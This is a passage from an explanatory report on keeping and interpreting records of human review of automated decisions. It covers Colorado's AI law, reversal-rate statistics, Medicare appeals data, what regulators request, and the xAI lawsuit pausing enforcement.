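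The developer's three-year retention period may also end too early for the deployer. If the developer writes the changelog for version 4.2 on 15 January 2027, Colorado requires it to keep that document until 15 January 2030. If a landlord is still using version 4.2 in December 2029 and refuses a tenant, the landlord must keep the records until December 2032, nearly three years after the developer may have discarded its explanation of how that version worked. The Act lets developers announce updates in public release notes if they notify each deployer directly, but a web page can disappear, so landlords should keep their own copies of the manual and the release notes.

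In the United States, an organisation that reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation has to preserve the relevant evidence, even past its usual retention period. Its lawyers usually issue an instruction called a legal hold. If the tenant writes in January 2030 threatening to sue for discrimination, the company has to stop the deletion due in March. The hold has to cover all four records, because the review log is of limited use if the developer's server deletes the system log on schedule. The company should therefore send the case number to the developer as soon as the hold begins.

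A legal hold can also be too broad. A company that keeps every tenant's records forever because one tenant has threatened to sue will accumulate data it has no reason to keep. In Europe this would conflict with the GDPR's limit on how long personal data can be stored. The regulation lets an organisation refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, but this exception covers only data relevant to the claim.

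Deleting an old entry breaks a hash chain, because an auditor can no longer recalculate its hash. A company can avoid this by keeping the personal data in the review file and putting only a hash of that file in the log. It can then delete the file and leave the hash in place. However, someone could work out what a short file had contained by hashing every possibility, such as every score from 0 to 100, and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company deletes the number together with the file.

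### Privacy of the log

A review log identifies people who have challenged the company. Another landlord might want to know which applicants have disputed a refusal, and a screening firm might pay for that information. The August draft prohibited deployers from retaliating against consumers for using their rights. California goes further and bars businesses from using request records for any purpose except reviewing and improving how they comply, and from sharing them with third parties unless the law requires it. A sensible company anywhere would keep the log from its leasing team, because a manager who sees "disputed renewal, 2027" may hold it against the tenant next time.

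The log should contain only the personal data it needs. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rule allowed deployers to collect only what was reasonably necessary to check the person's identity and deal with the request. Deployers had to delete identity-check data as soon as practical after reviewing the request. The entry in the lease case therefore records that the tenant passed a check through an existing account. Keeping a passport scan in the review file for three years would break the draft rule.

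Documents that support a data correction are harder to log. The draft allowed the deployer to process them only to consider whether the data were accurate, and its definition of processing included storage. Read literally, this barred the company from keeping the investigators' findings in the review file as evidence for the human review, even though another part of the draft required a record of the evidence the consumer had provided. The conflict disappears if the tenant submits the findings for both the correction and the human review, so the web form should ask whether the tenant is doing so. A company that receives only a correction request can note the document's date and title and what it proved, without keeping a copy.

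People may also want to read what the company has written about them. The August draft gave consumers access to the data used in the original decision, but it's unclear whether that included a reviewer's later notes. European law is broader. In the Nowak case, the Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's notes about a tenant are probably the tenant's personal data, so a reviewer in Europe should write them assuming the tenant will read them.

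Another decision of the court, C-579/21 from June 2023, determines whether the tenant can also learn the reviewer's name. A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank discovered that other staff had looked at his customer data in late 2013. When he asked who they were, the bank declined to name them but said it had been checking for a possible conflict of interest.

The court held that the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR covered the dates and purposes of these consultations, but generally not the names of employees who had acted under the bank's authority and on its instructions. The man could get the names only if he needed them to exercise his data protection rights effectively, and even then the bank had to take the employees' rights into account.

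The case concerned staff who looked up data. A reviewer who decides someone's request has a more important role than they do. The tenant may want to know whether the reviewer was independent, for example, but a job title and a statement that the reviewer took no part in the first decision will usually be enough. If the tenant has good evidence that the statement is false, the argument for naming the reviewer is much stronger.

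Colorado's August draft required the deployer to record the reviewer's identity but not to name the reviewer in its reply. If the log identifies reviewers by a code such as R-07, and the key is in a separate file, the deployer can hand over an entry without naming anyone. The deployer still needs the key to prove that R-07 had the right training.

### The cost of recording what reviewers considered

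In a comment on the October draft, summarised by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asked for records, made at the time, of what the human decision maker actually considered, because evidence can be available without anyone having considered it. Thornhill presented this as an additional safeguard and didn't claim that Colorado law already required it.

Business groups worried about the cost of the rules as they stood. CCIA warned in July that every notice of an adverse decision carries a right to request human review. It argued that if companies had to send these notices for routine operational matters, the volume would overwhelm them and leave fewer resources for people who had suffered real harm. This is a better argument for requiring fewer notices than for keeping less detailed review records. An employer that rejects 77 of 87 applicants needs 77 decision files, which its recruiting software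 probably creates anyway. If five of the rejected applicants ask for a review, the employer needs five entries in its review log.

Crenshaw complained that the department had provided no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and asked it to publish one. According to the Colorado Attorney General, anyone could formally request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication in the Colorado Register. That is very little time to read a long set of rules and decide whether to ask, and the complaint is reasonable whether or not anyone did. Industry figures don't settle the matter either, since the estimate from AFSA's member covered much more than record-keeping.

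Thornhill's proposal would probably add only a little work to reviews. Under the August draft, a reviewer already had to work out which factors mattered before writing the reply, and putting a copy in the review file takes no extra thought. If noting the documents during the review takes another ten minutes, a lender with sixty requests a year would spend ten hours a year on it. The proposal would add far more work if it also applied to the original decisions, because a recruiter who spends two minutes on each of 300 applications can't spend ten more documenting each one.

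Crenshaw also wanted the rules to say that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. A definition like this would make detailed records less risky for deployers. A company that fears a penalty for every blank field may prefer a short form that records little, and its lawyers may worry that candid notes will help the other side in a lawsuit. Reviewers who know this will write cautiously and copy wording that has caused no trouble before.

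How the deployer collects the information also matters. A reviewer can tick every box on a checklist of documents in five seconds, and a record of opened files doesn't show that the reviewer read them. Recording the whole screen would add little and would put the reviewer under constant surveillance. A better method is to have the reviewer name the documents that mattered and give one relevant fact from each before choosing an outcome. In the lease case, an entry might be "V-118: neighbour admitted causing the leak." A reviewer could still invent a fact, but an auditor could check it against the document in a minute.

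## What reversal rates show

The reversal rate is the share of completed reviews in which the reviewer changed the decision in the consumer's favour. If a landlord completes 40 reviews and changes 10 refusals, its reversal rate is 25%.

The reversal rate depends heavily on what the deployer counts. Suppose a lender receives 100 requests for review. It declines to review 20 because of cost or failed identity checks, borrowers withdraw 10, and 10 are still waiting when it compiles its figures. Reviewers complete the other 60 and change the refusal in 30 of them. The reversal rate is 50%, but only 30% of the people who asked have got a better decision. If 15 of the 30 received a smaller loan than they had applied for, the rate for full reversals is 25%. All three figures are accurate, so the lender has to state which one it is using.

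A system's error rate is the share of all its outputs that are wrong, and it can be very different from the reversal rate. Reviewers sometimes miss errors or reverse sound decisions. A reversal may also correct a person's mistake, such as a leasing agent's misreading of a correct score, or reflect new facts, such as a job that a borrower started after the refusal. People seldom dispute decisions in their favour, so a review log contains almost nothing about loans that the software should have refused.

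### Refusals that nobody disputes

Most refusals never reach a reviewer. Let a be the share of refusals that the deployer reviews, and r the share of those that it reverses. If the deployer had reviewed every refusal, it would have reversed at least a × r of them, if it upheld all the remaining ones, and at most a × r + (1 − a), if it reversed all the remaining ones.

If a landlord refuses 1,000 applicants, reviews 100 of the refusals and reverses 80, the share reviewed (a) is 0.1 and the reversal rate among those reviewed (r) is 0.8. Had the landlord reviewed all 1,000 refusals, at least 80 would have been reversed, and at most 80 + 900 = 980. The 80% reversal rate is therefore compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 8% to 98%.

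Two invented landlords show how the same rate can come from very different decisions. Both have reviewers who never make a mistake.

| | Landlord A | Landlord B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 800 |
| Wrongly refused applicants who ask for a review | 80 | 80 |
| Correct refusals | 800 | 200 |
| Correctly refused applicants who ask for a review | 20 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |

At Landlord A, applicants have a good idea of whether the refusal was a mistake, and those with a strong case are much more likely to ask for a review. At Landlord B, one applicant in ten asks for a review, however strong or weak their case. B makes four times as many wrong refusals as A, but the two review logs could look identical.

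A landlord can narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody disputed. Suppose it picks 50 of the 900 and its reviewers would reverse 5. That suggests about 90 reversals among the 900. Adding the original 80 gives 170, or 17% of all refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 28%. The reviewers will probably miss some errors because these files contain no letter from the applicant.

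### When there are only a few reviews

A small deployer also has to allow for chance. Suppose a company completes 30 reviews and reverses none. If its reviewers would reverse 5% of such cases in the long run, they would still uphold 30 in a row about 21% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a run like this has only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

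The underlying reversal rate could therefore be as high as about 9.5%. The table gives the same limit for other numbers of reviews.

| Reviews with no reversals | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and comparable. If the same faulty database entry affected all 30 applicants, they are closer to one case than to 30. The limit also applies only to cases like the ones reviewed. If the 30 people chose to request a review, the limit provides little evidence about refusals that nobody disputed, however many reviews the company completes.

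### Medicare Advantage appeals

American health insurance has some of the best published figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that about 33 million people used in 2024 in place of the government's traditional Medicare, which mainly serves people over 65. The plans often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health-policy research organisation, follows the requests from decision to appeal:

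- Insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part.
- Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials.
- Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that people appealed.

With a = 0.115 and r = 0.807, the share of denials that insurers would have overturned if everyone had appealed lies between 9% and 98%, or between about 380,000 and 4 million denials. Chance hardly matters with so many appeals, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the people who didn't appeal. The range for the insurer Kaiser is even wider, from 1% to 99%, because patients appealed only 1.6% of its denials and won 51% of those appeals.

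The government's data don't separate denials that involved scoring software from those that didn't, so these aren't reversal rates for automated decisions specifically. Many of the denials may have involved no such software, and federal rules require a doctor or another suitable health professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. A bill before Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI.

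*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, August 2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the apparent fall from 80.7% doesn't show that insurers became stricter. KFF also weighted each insurer's rate by its membership, because insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals.

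Weighting can make a large difference to a combined reversal rate. Suppose one insurer has two million members and overturns 40 of 100 denials on appeal, while another has one million members and overturns 810 of 900. Together they overturned 850 of 1,000, or 85%. Weighting each insurer's rate by membership instead gives (2 × 40% + 90%) ÷ 3, or about 57%.

Without the missing counts, nobody can work out what share of denials people appealed, or the range for 2025, which depends on that share. An insurer that reports overturning 0% doesn't have to say whether it upheld every denial or received no appeals. The federal agency that runs Medicare has since told insurers that it expects them to publish the counts, and it has proposed requiring them to do so.

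The new figures also show that insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual plans. The rate may be higher in Medicare Advantage because a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Patients in the other two programmes get no automatic outside review. According to KFF, the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look more carefully at the first appeal. If so, their higher reversal rate is partly a sign of better reviews.

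An average can also hide large differences between kinds of case. In traditional Medicare, people won 28.7% of their appeals against prior-authorisation denials in 2022. They won 63.9% of appeals over wheelchairs and other medical equipment and supplies, though they appealed against only 1.5% of those denials. For ambulance transport, they appealed against 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of those appeals. A lender that combines mortgages and store cards in one reversal rate could hide a similar difference.

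### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to handle complaints from users about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Qualified staff must supervise this process, and platforms can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Platforms must publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. Reversals and system errors are different measures under the Act, since platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

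The complaint figures cover decisions about both spam accounts and political speech, many of them made by human moderators. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so a reversal may restore a user's post or remove one at someone else's request. A combined reversal rate therefore doesn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

### Why few people ask

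Even in Medicare Advantage, where appeals usually succeed, people challenge only about one denial in nine, up from 7.5% in 2019. KFF says appealing can be complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors, and its earlier research found that a quarter of insured adults had difficulty with specific terms their insurer used. A doctor may also prescribe something else or submit a new request instead of appealing.

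Rejected tenants and job applicants have other reasons for not disputing a refusal. Some never read the notice or don't realise that they can ask for a person to review the decision. By the time a review ends, someone else may have the apartment, so applying elsewhere may be a better use of time than writing a letter. A tenant who still lives in the building may not want to annoy the landlord. Others accept that the refusal was right. Only this last group gives any reason to think that undisputed refusals are mostly sound.

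Patients often have a doctor who knows the rules and can write the appeal for them. Few rejected tenants have similar help, so Colorado landlords may well have a smaller share of their refusals disputed than health insurers do.

Making it easier to request a review can lower the reversal rate while helping more people. Suppose Landlord A adds a link for requesting a review to its refusal notices. Requests from wrongly refused applicants double from 80 to 160, and requests from correctly refused applicants rise from 20 to 240. The reversal rate falls from 80% to 40%, but twice as many people get the apartment they should have had. A regulator that looked only at the rate might think the landlord's reviews had become worse.

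### High and low rates

A high reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were bad. It can also mean that people sent new evidence, or that reviewers were generous, perhaps because approving a request takes less effort than defending a refusal. KFF says of the Medicare Advantage figures that insurers may have denied requests they should have approved, or that the original requests may have lacked required documents.

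A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. The original decisions may have been good, or reviewers may have accepted whatever the software produced, as many participants in automation-bias experiments did. A deployer can also get a low rate by discouraging people with the strongest cases from requesting review. If its request form requires documents that only well-organised applicants can find, others with strong claims may give up.

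Colorado's August draft wouldn't have settled which explanation was right. Under the draft, developers should explain how to monitor their systems, including through aggregate data where appropriate, and deployers could tell consumers how often each output occurred. But it didn't require anyone to calculate a reversal rate, and its six review records didn't include the total number of refusals. Adding a few fields to the log would help show which explanation is right.

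| Field | Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for reversal | Most reversals correct the same wrong data source | Bad first decisions |
| New evidence | Most reversals rely on documents dated after the refusal | Circumstances changed |
| Minutes spent | Upheld refusals take one minute, reversals take forty | Reviewers may uphold by default |
| Reviewer | One reviewer reverses far more than the others on similar cases | Reviewers apply different standards |
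| Group | Reviewers reverse refusals of women more often than those of men | The first decisions may treat women worse |

The new-evidence field should record when the document was created and whether the deployer could have obtained it before the first decision. A payslip from a job that began after the refusal is new, but a rent ledger that was already in the landlord's own accounting software isn't, even if the tenant was the first to mention it. A landlord who labels both as new evidence can make a careless first decision look reasonable.

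Comparing reviewers works best when the deployer assigns cases at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 randomly assigned requests, and one reverses 60 refusals while the other reverses 10. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If both had decided all 200 requests, they would probably have disagreed on at least half. The deployer can't tell from the log which reviewer is right, so it would need a third person to read a sample of both reviewers' cases. If assignment isn't random and the first reviewer handles all the mistaken-identity cases, the gap may instead be due to differences between the cases.

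Results by group are harder to interpret. If reviewers reverse 4 of 10 refusals of women and 1 of 10 refusals of men, the gap could be due to chance, which alone would produce one at least that large about three times in ten. Even with larger numbers, a gap could arise because women wait until they have a stronger case before asking for review. The deployer should therefore also compare how often each group asks.

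Some deployers won't have the data for this. Federal credit rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. A deployer that is allowed to hold this information should keep it from the reviewers and use it only for the totals.

The deployer needs figures from outside the review log to see whether people are giving up before they request a review. It can count the notices it sent, the people who opened the request form and the people who submitted it. If 300 people open the form and 40 submit it, the form is a likely problem.

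### Does a reversal show that the review was meaningful?

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft stated that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". Whether the rules adopted in November kept this sentence is unconfirmed.

A reversal suggests that the reviewer had the necessary authority, but it doesn't prove that they carried out the review the Act describes. A manager who tosses a coin for each request will reverse about half the refusals without reading any evidence. One who gives in to every applicant who threatens to sue and ignores the rest will also reverse some refusals this way.

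An applicant whose refusal is reversed by chance is unlikely to complain, but the careless review harms other people. A reviewer who reverses a refusal without finding out what went wrong leaves the error in place for the next applicant. If a landlord has only one vacant apartment, the reversal may also take it from someone with a better claim.

Treating reversals as proof of good reviews could also encourage companies to manufacture reversals. A retailer could overturn its denials of a few store cards with $300 limits and cite those reversals when someone questions how it handles larger loans.

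A landlord could go further and refuse people it is willing to accept. Suppose it raises its pass mark and turns away 400 such applicants, of whom 40 ask for a review. It accepts all 40, recording a full reversal for each, so its reversal rate is 100%. The other 360 look for somewhere else to live. The landlord has in effect chosen its tenants by whether they made the effort to ask for a review.

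Conversely, a company may worry that a high reversal rate will look like an admission that its software is bad, and press its reviewers to uphold more refusals. The draft's ban on steering by upper management should rule out both a cap on reversals and a minimum quota. It would be safer for managers to set a target for how often a colleague who hasn't seen the score reaches the same result as the reviewer.

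## What regulators ask for first

Companies seldom publish their review logs or reversal rates, so outsiders usually see them only if a regulator or a court demands them. A small company that expects regulators to ask for the log first may build it before its notices, training and decision files. That would be a mistake if an investigator is just as likely to start with those.

### Who makes the claim

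*Regulators' Scary Demand on Insurance AI*, an article in the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership, argues that regulators want to know about the decision in dispute and care little about average performance. According to the article, most insurers can produce accuracy figures, but almost none have a record of who reviewed a disputed decision, what training that person had, how long the review took and whether the reviewer could override the model.

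The article describes the contents of one review file, not a list of all requests. Its support is also weak, because it cites only general rules and guidance, and no request that a regulator sent to an insurer. The EU AI Act's high-risk category for insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. Much of SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on models, concerns testing a model's overall performance. B-15, from Canada's financial regulator, is a guideline on climate risk.

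The Keystone Insights newsletter *A policy. A disclaimer. A slide deck* argues that a company is already making automated decisions, whatever its policy says, if it can't send an opt-out to a real human reviewer and log the decision. The newsletter calls this an operational view, not a legal one, so it isn't evidence of what regulators request.

Two law firms' comments on Colorado's August draft give good reasons to keep records of human review, but they don't show what an investigator would ask for first. Fisher Phillips told employers that the draft spelled out the records they would need to prove that a review took place. Seyfarth described human review under the draft as a staffed, documented process.

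Some advisers may rely on experience that they can't share, because regulators' information demands are often confidential. A lawyer who has helped five clients answer them knows what regulators asked those clients for, but readers can't check this, and one lawyer's clients would be a poor sample. Advisers who sell record-keeping services also have a commercial reason to emphasize the log.

### The reasoning behind it

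Readers can still assess the reasoning without seeing any confidential letters. The argument has four premises:

1. The law requires the company to keep a record of its reviews.
2. A log is cheap to produce and easy to compare with other companies' logs.
3. A log shows what the company did, whereas a policy shows what it intended to do.
4. A log lets an investigator choose which cases to examine.

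The legal duty to log requests varies by jurisdiction. California requires a record of each request, but a Colorado deployer might comply by keeping a complete file on each request, without a running list. Where the law requires a log, it usually requires notices and other documents too, so the duty doesn't explain why a regulator would ask for the log first.

A company that keeps its log in a spreadsheet can produce it in minutes, and sorting it by date shows which replies were late. But a written policy takes even less work to produce, because it contains no personal data for the company's lawyers to check first. Logs from different companies are also hard to compare unless the regulator has told companies how to fill in each field. Suppose one landlord records the day a letter arrives and another records the day an employee opens it, a week later. A review that takes 50 days according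 to the first log would take 43 according to the second, and would seem to meet a 45-day limit.

The contrast between policy and practice is the best part of the argument. A company can promise a careful review within 45 days and still review nothing all year, but that is much less likely if its log has thirty dated entries with reviewers' names. However, the company writes the log itself, so an investigator needs the review files and probably some interviews to find out what reviewers did.

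The log is useful for choosing cases. Suppose a lender's log has 400 entries, and in 20 of those cases the reviewer simply accepted the score. An investigator who opens 30 files at random has about an 80% chance of picking at least one of the 20. The chance of missing all of them is

C(380, 30) ÷ C(400, 30) ≈ 0.20

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from n. The investigator could probably do better by sorting the log and opening the quickest reviews first.

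If the lender had left those 20 requests out of the log, the investigator couldn't have picked any of them, however many files they opened. An investigator looking for wrongful refusals would do better with a list of all adverse decisions, which also covers people who never asked for a review.

### Published procedures

Medicare programme audits offer the best support for the claim. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses them to check private plans. Under the protocols of recent years, an audit begins like this:

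1. CMS sends the insurer an engagement letter that names the parts of its business under audit.
2. Within five business days, the insurer lists any relevant problems that it has already disclosed to CMS.
3. Within fifteen business days, the insurer submits "universes", which are complete lists of the cases of each type in the audit period. Each case has its own row, and CMS prescribes the columns. Initial coverage decisions and appeals go in separate universes.
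4. CMS checks some of the rows against the insurer's own systems.
5. CMS tests the lists for late decisions and picks sample cases, whose files the insurer then has to show.

At the start of an audit, CMS asks for the universe of appeals, a list that closely resembles a review log. CMS prescribes the columns, so it can compare insurers without working out what each one meant by "received". The list of initial decisions is due the same day, and CMS needs it to find wrongful denials that nobody appealed. The audits cover appeals whether or not software played a part in the denial.

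The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state's attorney general issue a civil investigative demand after receiving a complaint through the office's website. The Act lists what the attorney general may request. Most of the items are high-level descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs. The attorney general may also ask for performance metrics, known limitations and an account of how the company monitors the system and protects users after release.

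The Act doesn't mention review logs, but one could come under those safeguards or under a final item that covers other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. Because the Act also gives Texans no general right to human review, many companies there will have no log to hand over.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state insurance regulators, published a draft questionnaire called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 2025, and a group of states planned to pilot it in 2026. The first of its four parts is an inventory of how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what. The others cover how the insurer governs its AI systems, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. A regulator could ask about human review under governance, but none of the four parts is a list of disputed decisions.

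Britain's Information Commissioner's Office usually audits organisations by agreement, though it can compel an audit. Its auditors ask for policies and procedures before they visit, then interview staff and check records to see whether staff follow them. The argument for the log assumes that policies show only intentions. If so, auditors have reason to check them against records, but they can still read the policies first.

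In *Human review*, part of its audit material on AI, the ICO expects organisations to document how human reviewers will test a system for accuracy and bias, including the sample size and the target accuracy. It also expects them to log when a person overrides an AI decision. A log that contained only overrides would omit the decisions reviewers upheld, so an auditor who saw 30 overrides couldn't tell whether they came from 40 reviews or 4,000.

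The California Privacy Protection Agency can audit businesses with or without notice and can subpoena records. Its regulations don't specify what it must ask for first. They require a business that uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for significant decisions to carry out a risk assessment, and to send the full report within 30 days if the agency or the state's attorney general asks for it. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess systems they were already using before 2026, so in the first year the agency may find it easier to get records of requests, which businesses must already keep.

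Authorities enforcing the EU's AI Act can require the provider of a high-risk system to supply technical documentation and the automatic system logs under its control. Some deployers, including public bodies and many lenders, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and notify the authority of the results. The assessment must describe the deployer's human oversight measures, so the authority may know how oversight is supposed to work before it requests anything. The GDPR also gives data protection authorities broad powers to obtain information, which they could use to demand a log of review requests.

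| Regulator | First item | Do review records appear? |
|---|---|---|
| CMS, Medicare programme audits | Problems already disclosed, then complete lists of cases | Yes, as a list of appeals |
| Texas attorney general | No set order. Mostly descriptions of the system | Not by name |
| US insurance commissioners' draft tool | Number and uses of AI systems | Not as a list of requests |
| ICO | Policies and procedures | Yes, as a log of overrides |
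| California Privacy Protection Agency | No set order. Risk assessment due within 30 days of a demand | Yes, in records of privacy requests |
| EU AI Act authorities | No set order. Technical documentation and system logs available on request | The Act requires no log of requests |
| Colorado Attorney General | No published procedure | Yes, in the August draft rules |

These procedures may change, particularly the insurance tool, which was still a draft in 2025.

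### Routine examinations and complaints

In a routine examination, such as a Medicare audit, the regulator has no particular case in mind and needs a list of cases to choose from. An investigation that follows a complaint starts with the case complained about.

Suppose the Denver applicant complains in May 2027 that the property company never answered her letter. The investigator will want the refusal notice, the score and records of anything the company did after her letter arrived. At this stage, the investigator will use the log mainly to check whether the company recorded her request. If the log has no entry for 5 March, that supports her account.

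An investigator who suspects that the company ignored other people too would then ask for every request since January, including any that arrived through the web form or by post but were not logged.

A regulator can request twenty kinds of document in a single information demand with one deadline, so it doesn't always ask for one kind first. The company will probably send its policies first because they are ready, while the investigator may start with the log of review requests because it is short.

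Medicare's procedure gives some support to the claim that regulators ask for the list of appeals first, although that list arrives together with the list of initial decisions. The ICO starts with policies and the insurance commissioners' draft starts with a count of systems, so the claim doesn't hold for regulators in general. There is even less support for saying that this happens often. Testing that would take a count of actual information demands and what each one asked for, and none seems to have been published. It is safer to say that a regulator examining how a company handles disputes will probably want a list of them early on.

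### How Colorado can enforce its Act

Colorado has no enforcement practice yet because its Act hasn't taken effect. Only the Attorney General can enforce it. District attorneys also enforce the rest of the state's consumer-protection act, but they can't bring cases under this part, and neither can consumers. A tenant whose request goes unanswered can complain to the Attorney General or look for a claim under another law.

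The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act's first budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. That is about sixteen extra hours a week for a law that covers seven domains. Medicare-style audits seem unlikely with that staffing. Most investigations will probably start with complaints, so the department is less likely to ask for the log first.

Once the Attorney General has reason to suspect a violation, the consumer-protection act allows the office to demand written statements and subpoena documents. An early question may be whether the ADMT Act covers the software. That depends partly on whether someone saw the output before or while deciding. An investigator could learn this from the decision file but not from the review log, even a perfect one.

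The Attorney General's office may also be able to ask for a risk assessment. Unlike the ADMT Act, the Colorado Privacy Act requires many companies to assess certain risky kinds of profiling and to show the office the assessment on request. The Privacy Act generally doesn't protect job applicants or employees, so an employer may have no such assessment of its hiring software.

If the Attorney General considers a violation curable, the office must send the company a notice of violation before taking action. The company then has sixty days from receipt to fix the problem. The Attorney General doesn't have to offer this period if the office can show that the company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly.

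National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) mentions only the exceptions for knowing and repeat violations. Whether a violation can be cured may matter just as much. A company can fix a missing reply by doing the review, but it can't give the applicant an apartment that someone else has already rented. It also can't recreate a log it never kept, though it can add some dates from old emails if it marks those entries as reconstructed. Backdated entries would look like an attempt to deceive.

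The sixty days are unlikely to help a company prepare for the first information demand, because the Attorney General must identify a violation before sending the notice and will often have to ask for documents to do that.

According to the National Law Review, fines can reach $20,000 per violation. Colorado's consumer-protection act counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction, so a company that ignored 25 requests could be fined up to $500,000. An accurate log would let an investigator quickly count the ignored requests, which gives a dishonest company a reason to keep a poor one. But failing to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance is also a violation, even if every review was done well.

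The subsection on cure periods expires on 1 January 2030. It also requires the Attorney General to report to the legislature each January, starting in 2028, on the cases filed and completed and the cure periods offered and missed. Unless the legislature extends the subsection, only the 2028 and 2029 reports will be compulsory. They will show how often the office acted, but they don't have to include what its investigators asked for.

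In the letter that Crenshaw quoted, the department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which are presumably also knowing ones. The cases the office most wants to bring may therefore be those for which it doesn't have to offer a cure period. To prove intent, an investigator would look for emails and instructions to reviewers. The log could help by showing that managers knew about dozens of overdue requests and did nothing.

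This focus may not last, because the next Attorney General can choose different priorities. Phil Weiser's second and final term as Attorney General ends in January 2027, days after the Act takes effect.

### The xAI lawsuit

For now, a court order bars the Attorney General from opening an investigation under the Act. xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, arguing that designing an AI model is protected speech and that the law would force it to redesign its product to reflect Colorado's views on fairness. It also brought due process and commerce clause claims. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law.

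Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that Attorney General Weiser and the plaintiffs filed a joint request the same day to pause enforcement. In it, Weiser stated that his office didn't intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the rulemaking finished.

In the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a revised version of the request, so the pause doesn't mean that the court found the law unconstitutional. The order bars the Attorney General from starting enforcement, including an investigation, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would block enforcement while the lawsuit continued. The order also covers any replacement law from the same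 legislative session, so it applies to the 2026 Act.

The order does not limit its protection to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) likewise reported, without restricting this to xAI, that the order protects alleged violations during the period from penalties and investigation. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* refers to an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, which might suggest that other companies were still exposed.

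As written, the order protects those violations even after the pause ends. Suppose the court refuses the injunction on 1 March 2027, so the protected period runs until 15 March. The Denver property company should have sent its refusal notice by 3 March but sends it on 10 March. The applicant asks for a review on 12 March, and the company never replies. The Attorney General can't investigate the late notice but can investigate the missing reply, which was due on 26 April if the 45-day limit applies.

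xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to file its motion. Counting from 19 November gives a deadline of 17 December 2026, but according to Staney the rules weren't yet final in early December, so the 28 days may not have started. No filing had been reported by then.

xAI may also have less to challenge. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 Act removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the lawsuit, which makes many of its claims moot. The case didn't end with the old law, however, and Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, listed it as ongoing on 1 June. The order lets xAI amend its complaint if necessary. It doesn't specify what happens if xAI never files the motion, in which case the Attorney General would probably have to ask the court to lift the pause.

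The order covers only the 2024 law and its replacement. A Colorado agency investigating a discriminatory refusal could still demand a company's review log under the state's anti-discrimination law, even while the Attorney General can't open an investigation under the ADMT Act.

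## What review records have proved in actual cases

While Colorado's enforcement is on hold, evidence of how well companies' records hold up must come from disputes under other laws. The best-known ones concern drivers, patients and borrowers, and most are about whether a person took part in the original decision. The disputes below show what happens when someone asks a company to prove its claim that people considered each case, though none depended on a log of requests for human review.

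The cases differ in legal standing, and only some of them produced a finding.

| Case | What people were supposed to do | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2023 | Two employees agree before a driver loses an account for fraud | Appeal court ruling against Uber |
| Uber, 2026 | The regulator found no human role in the decisions it penalised | Fine, under appeal |
| Earnest, 2025 | Senior staff approve exceptions to a lending model | Settlement without admission |
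| Hamburg credit-card company, 2025 | Nothing, because the decisions were fully automated | Fine that the company accepted |
| Cigna, from 2023 | Doctors decide whether treatment was medically necessary | Lawsuit, no finding on the facts as of May 2025 |
| UnitedHealth, from 2023 | Staff decide on coverage, with software as a guide | Lawsuit, ongoing in March 2025 |

### Missing records: Uber's risk team

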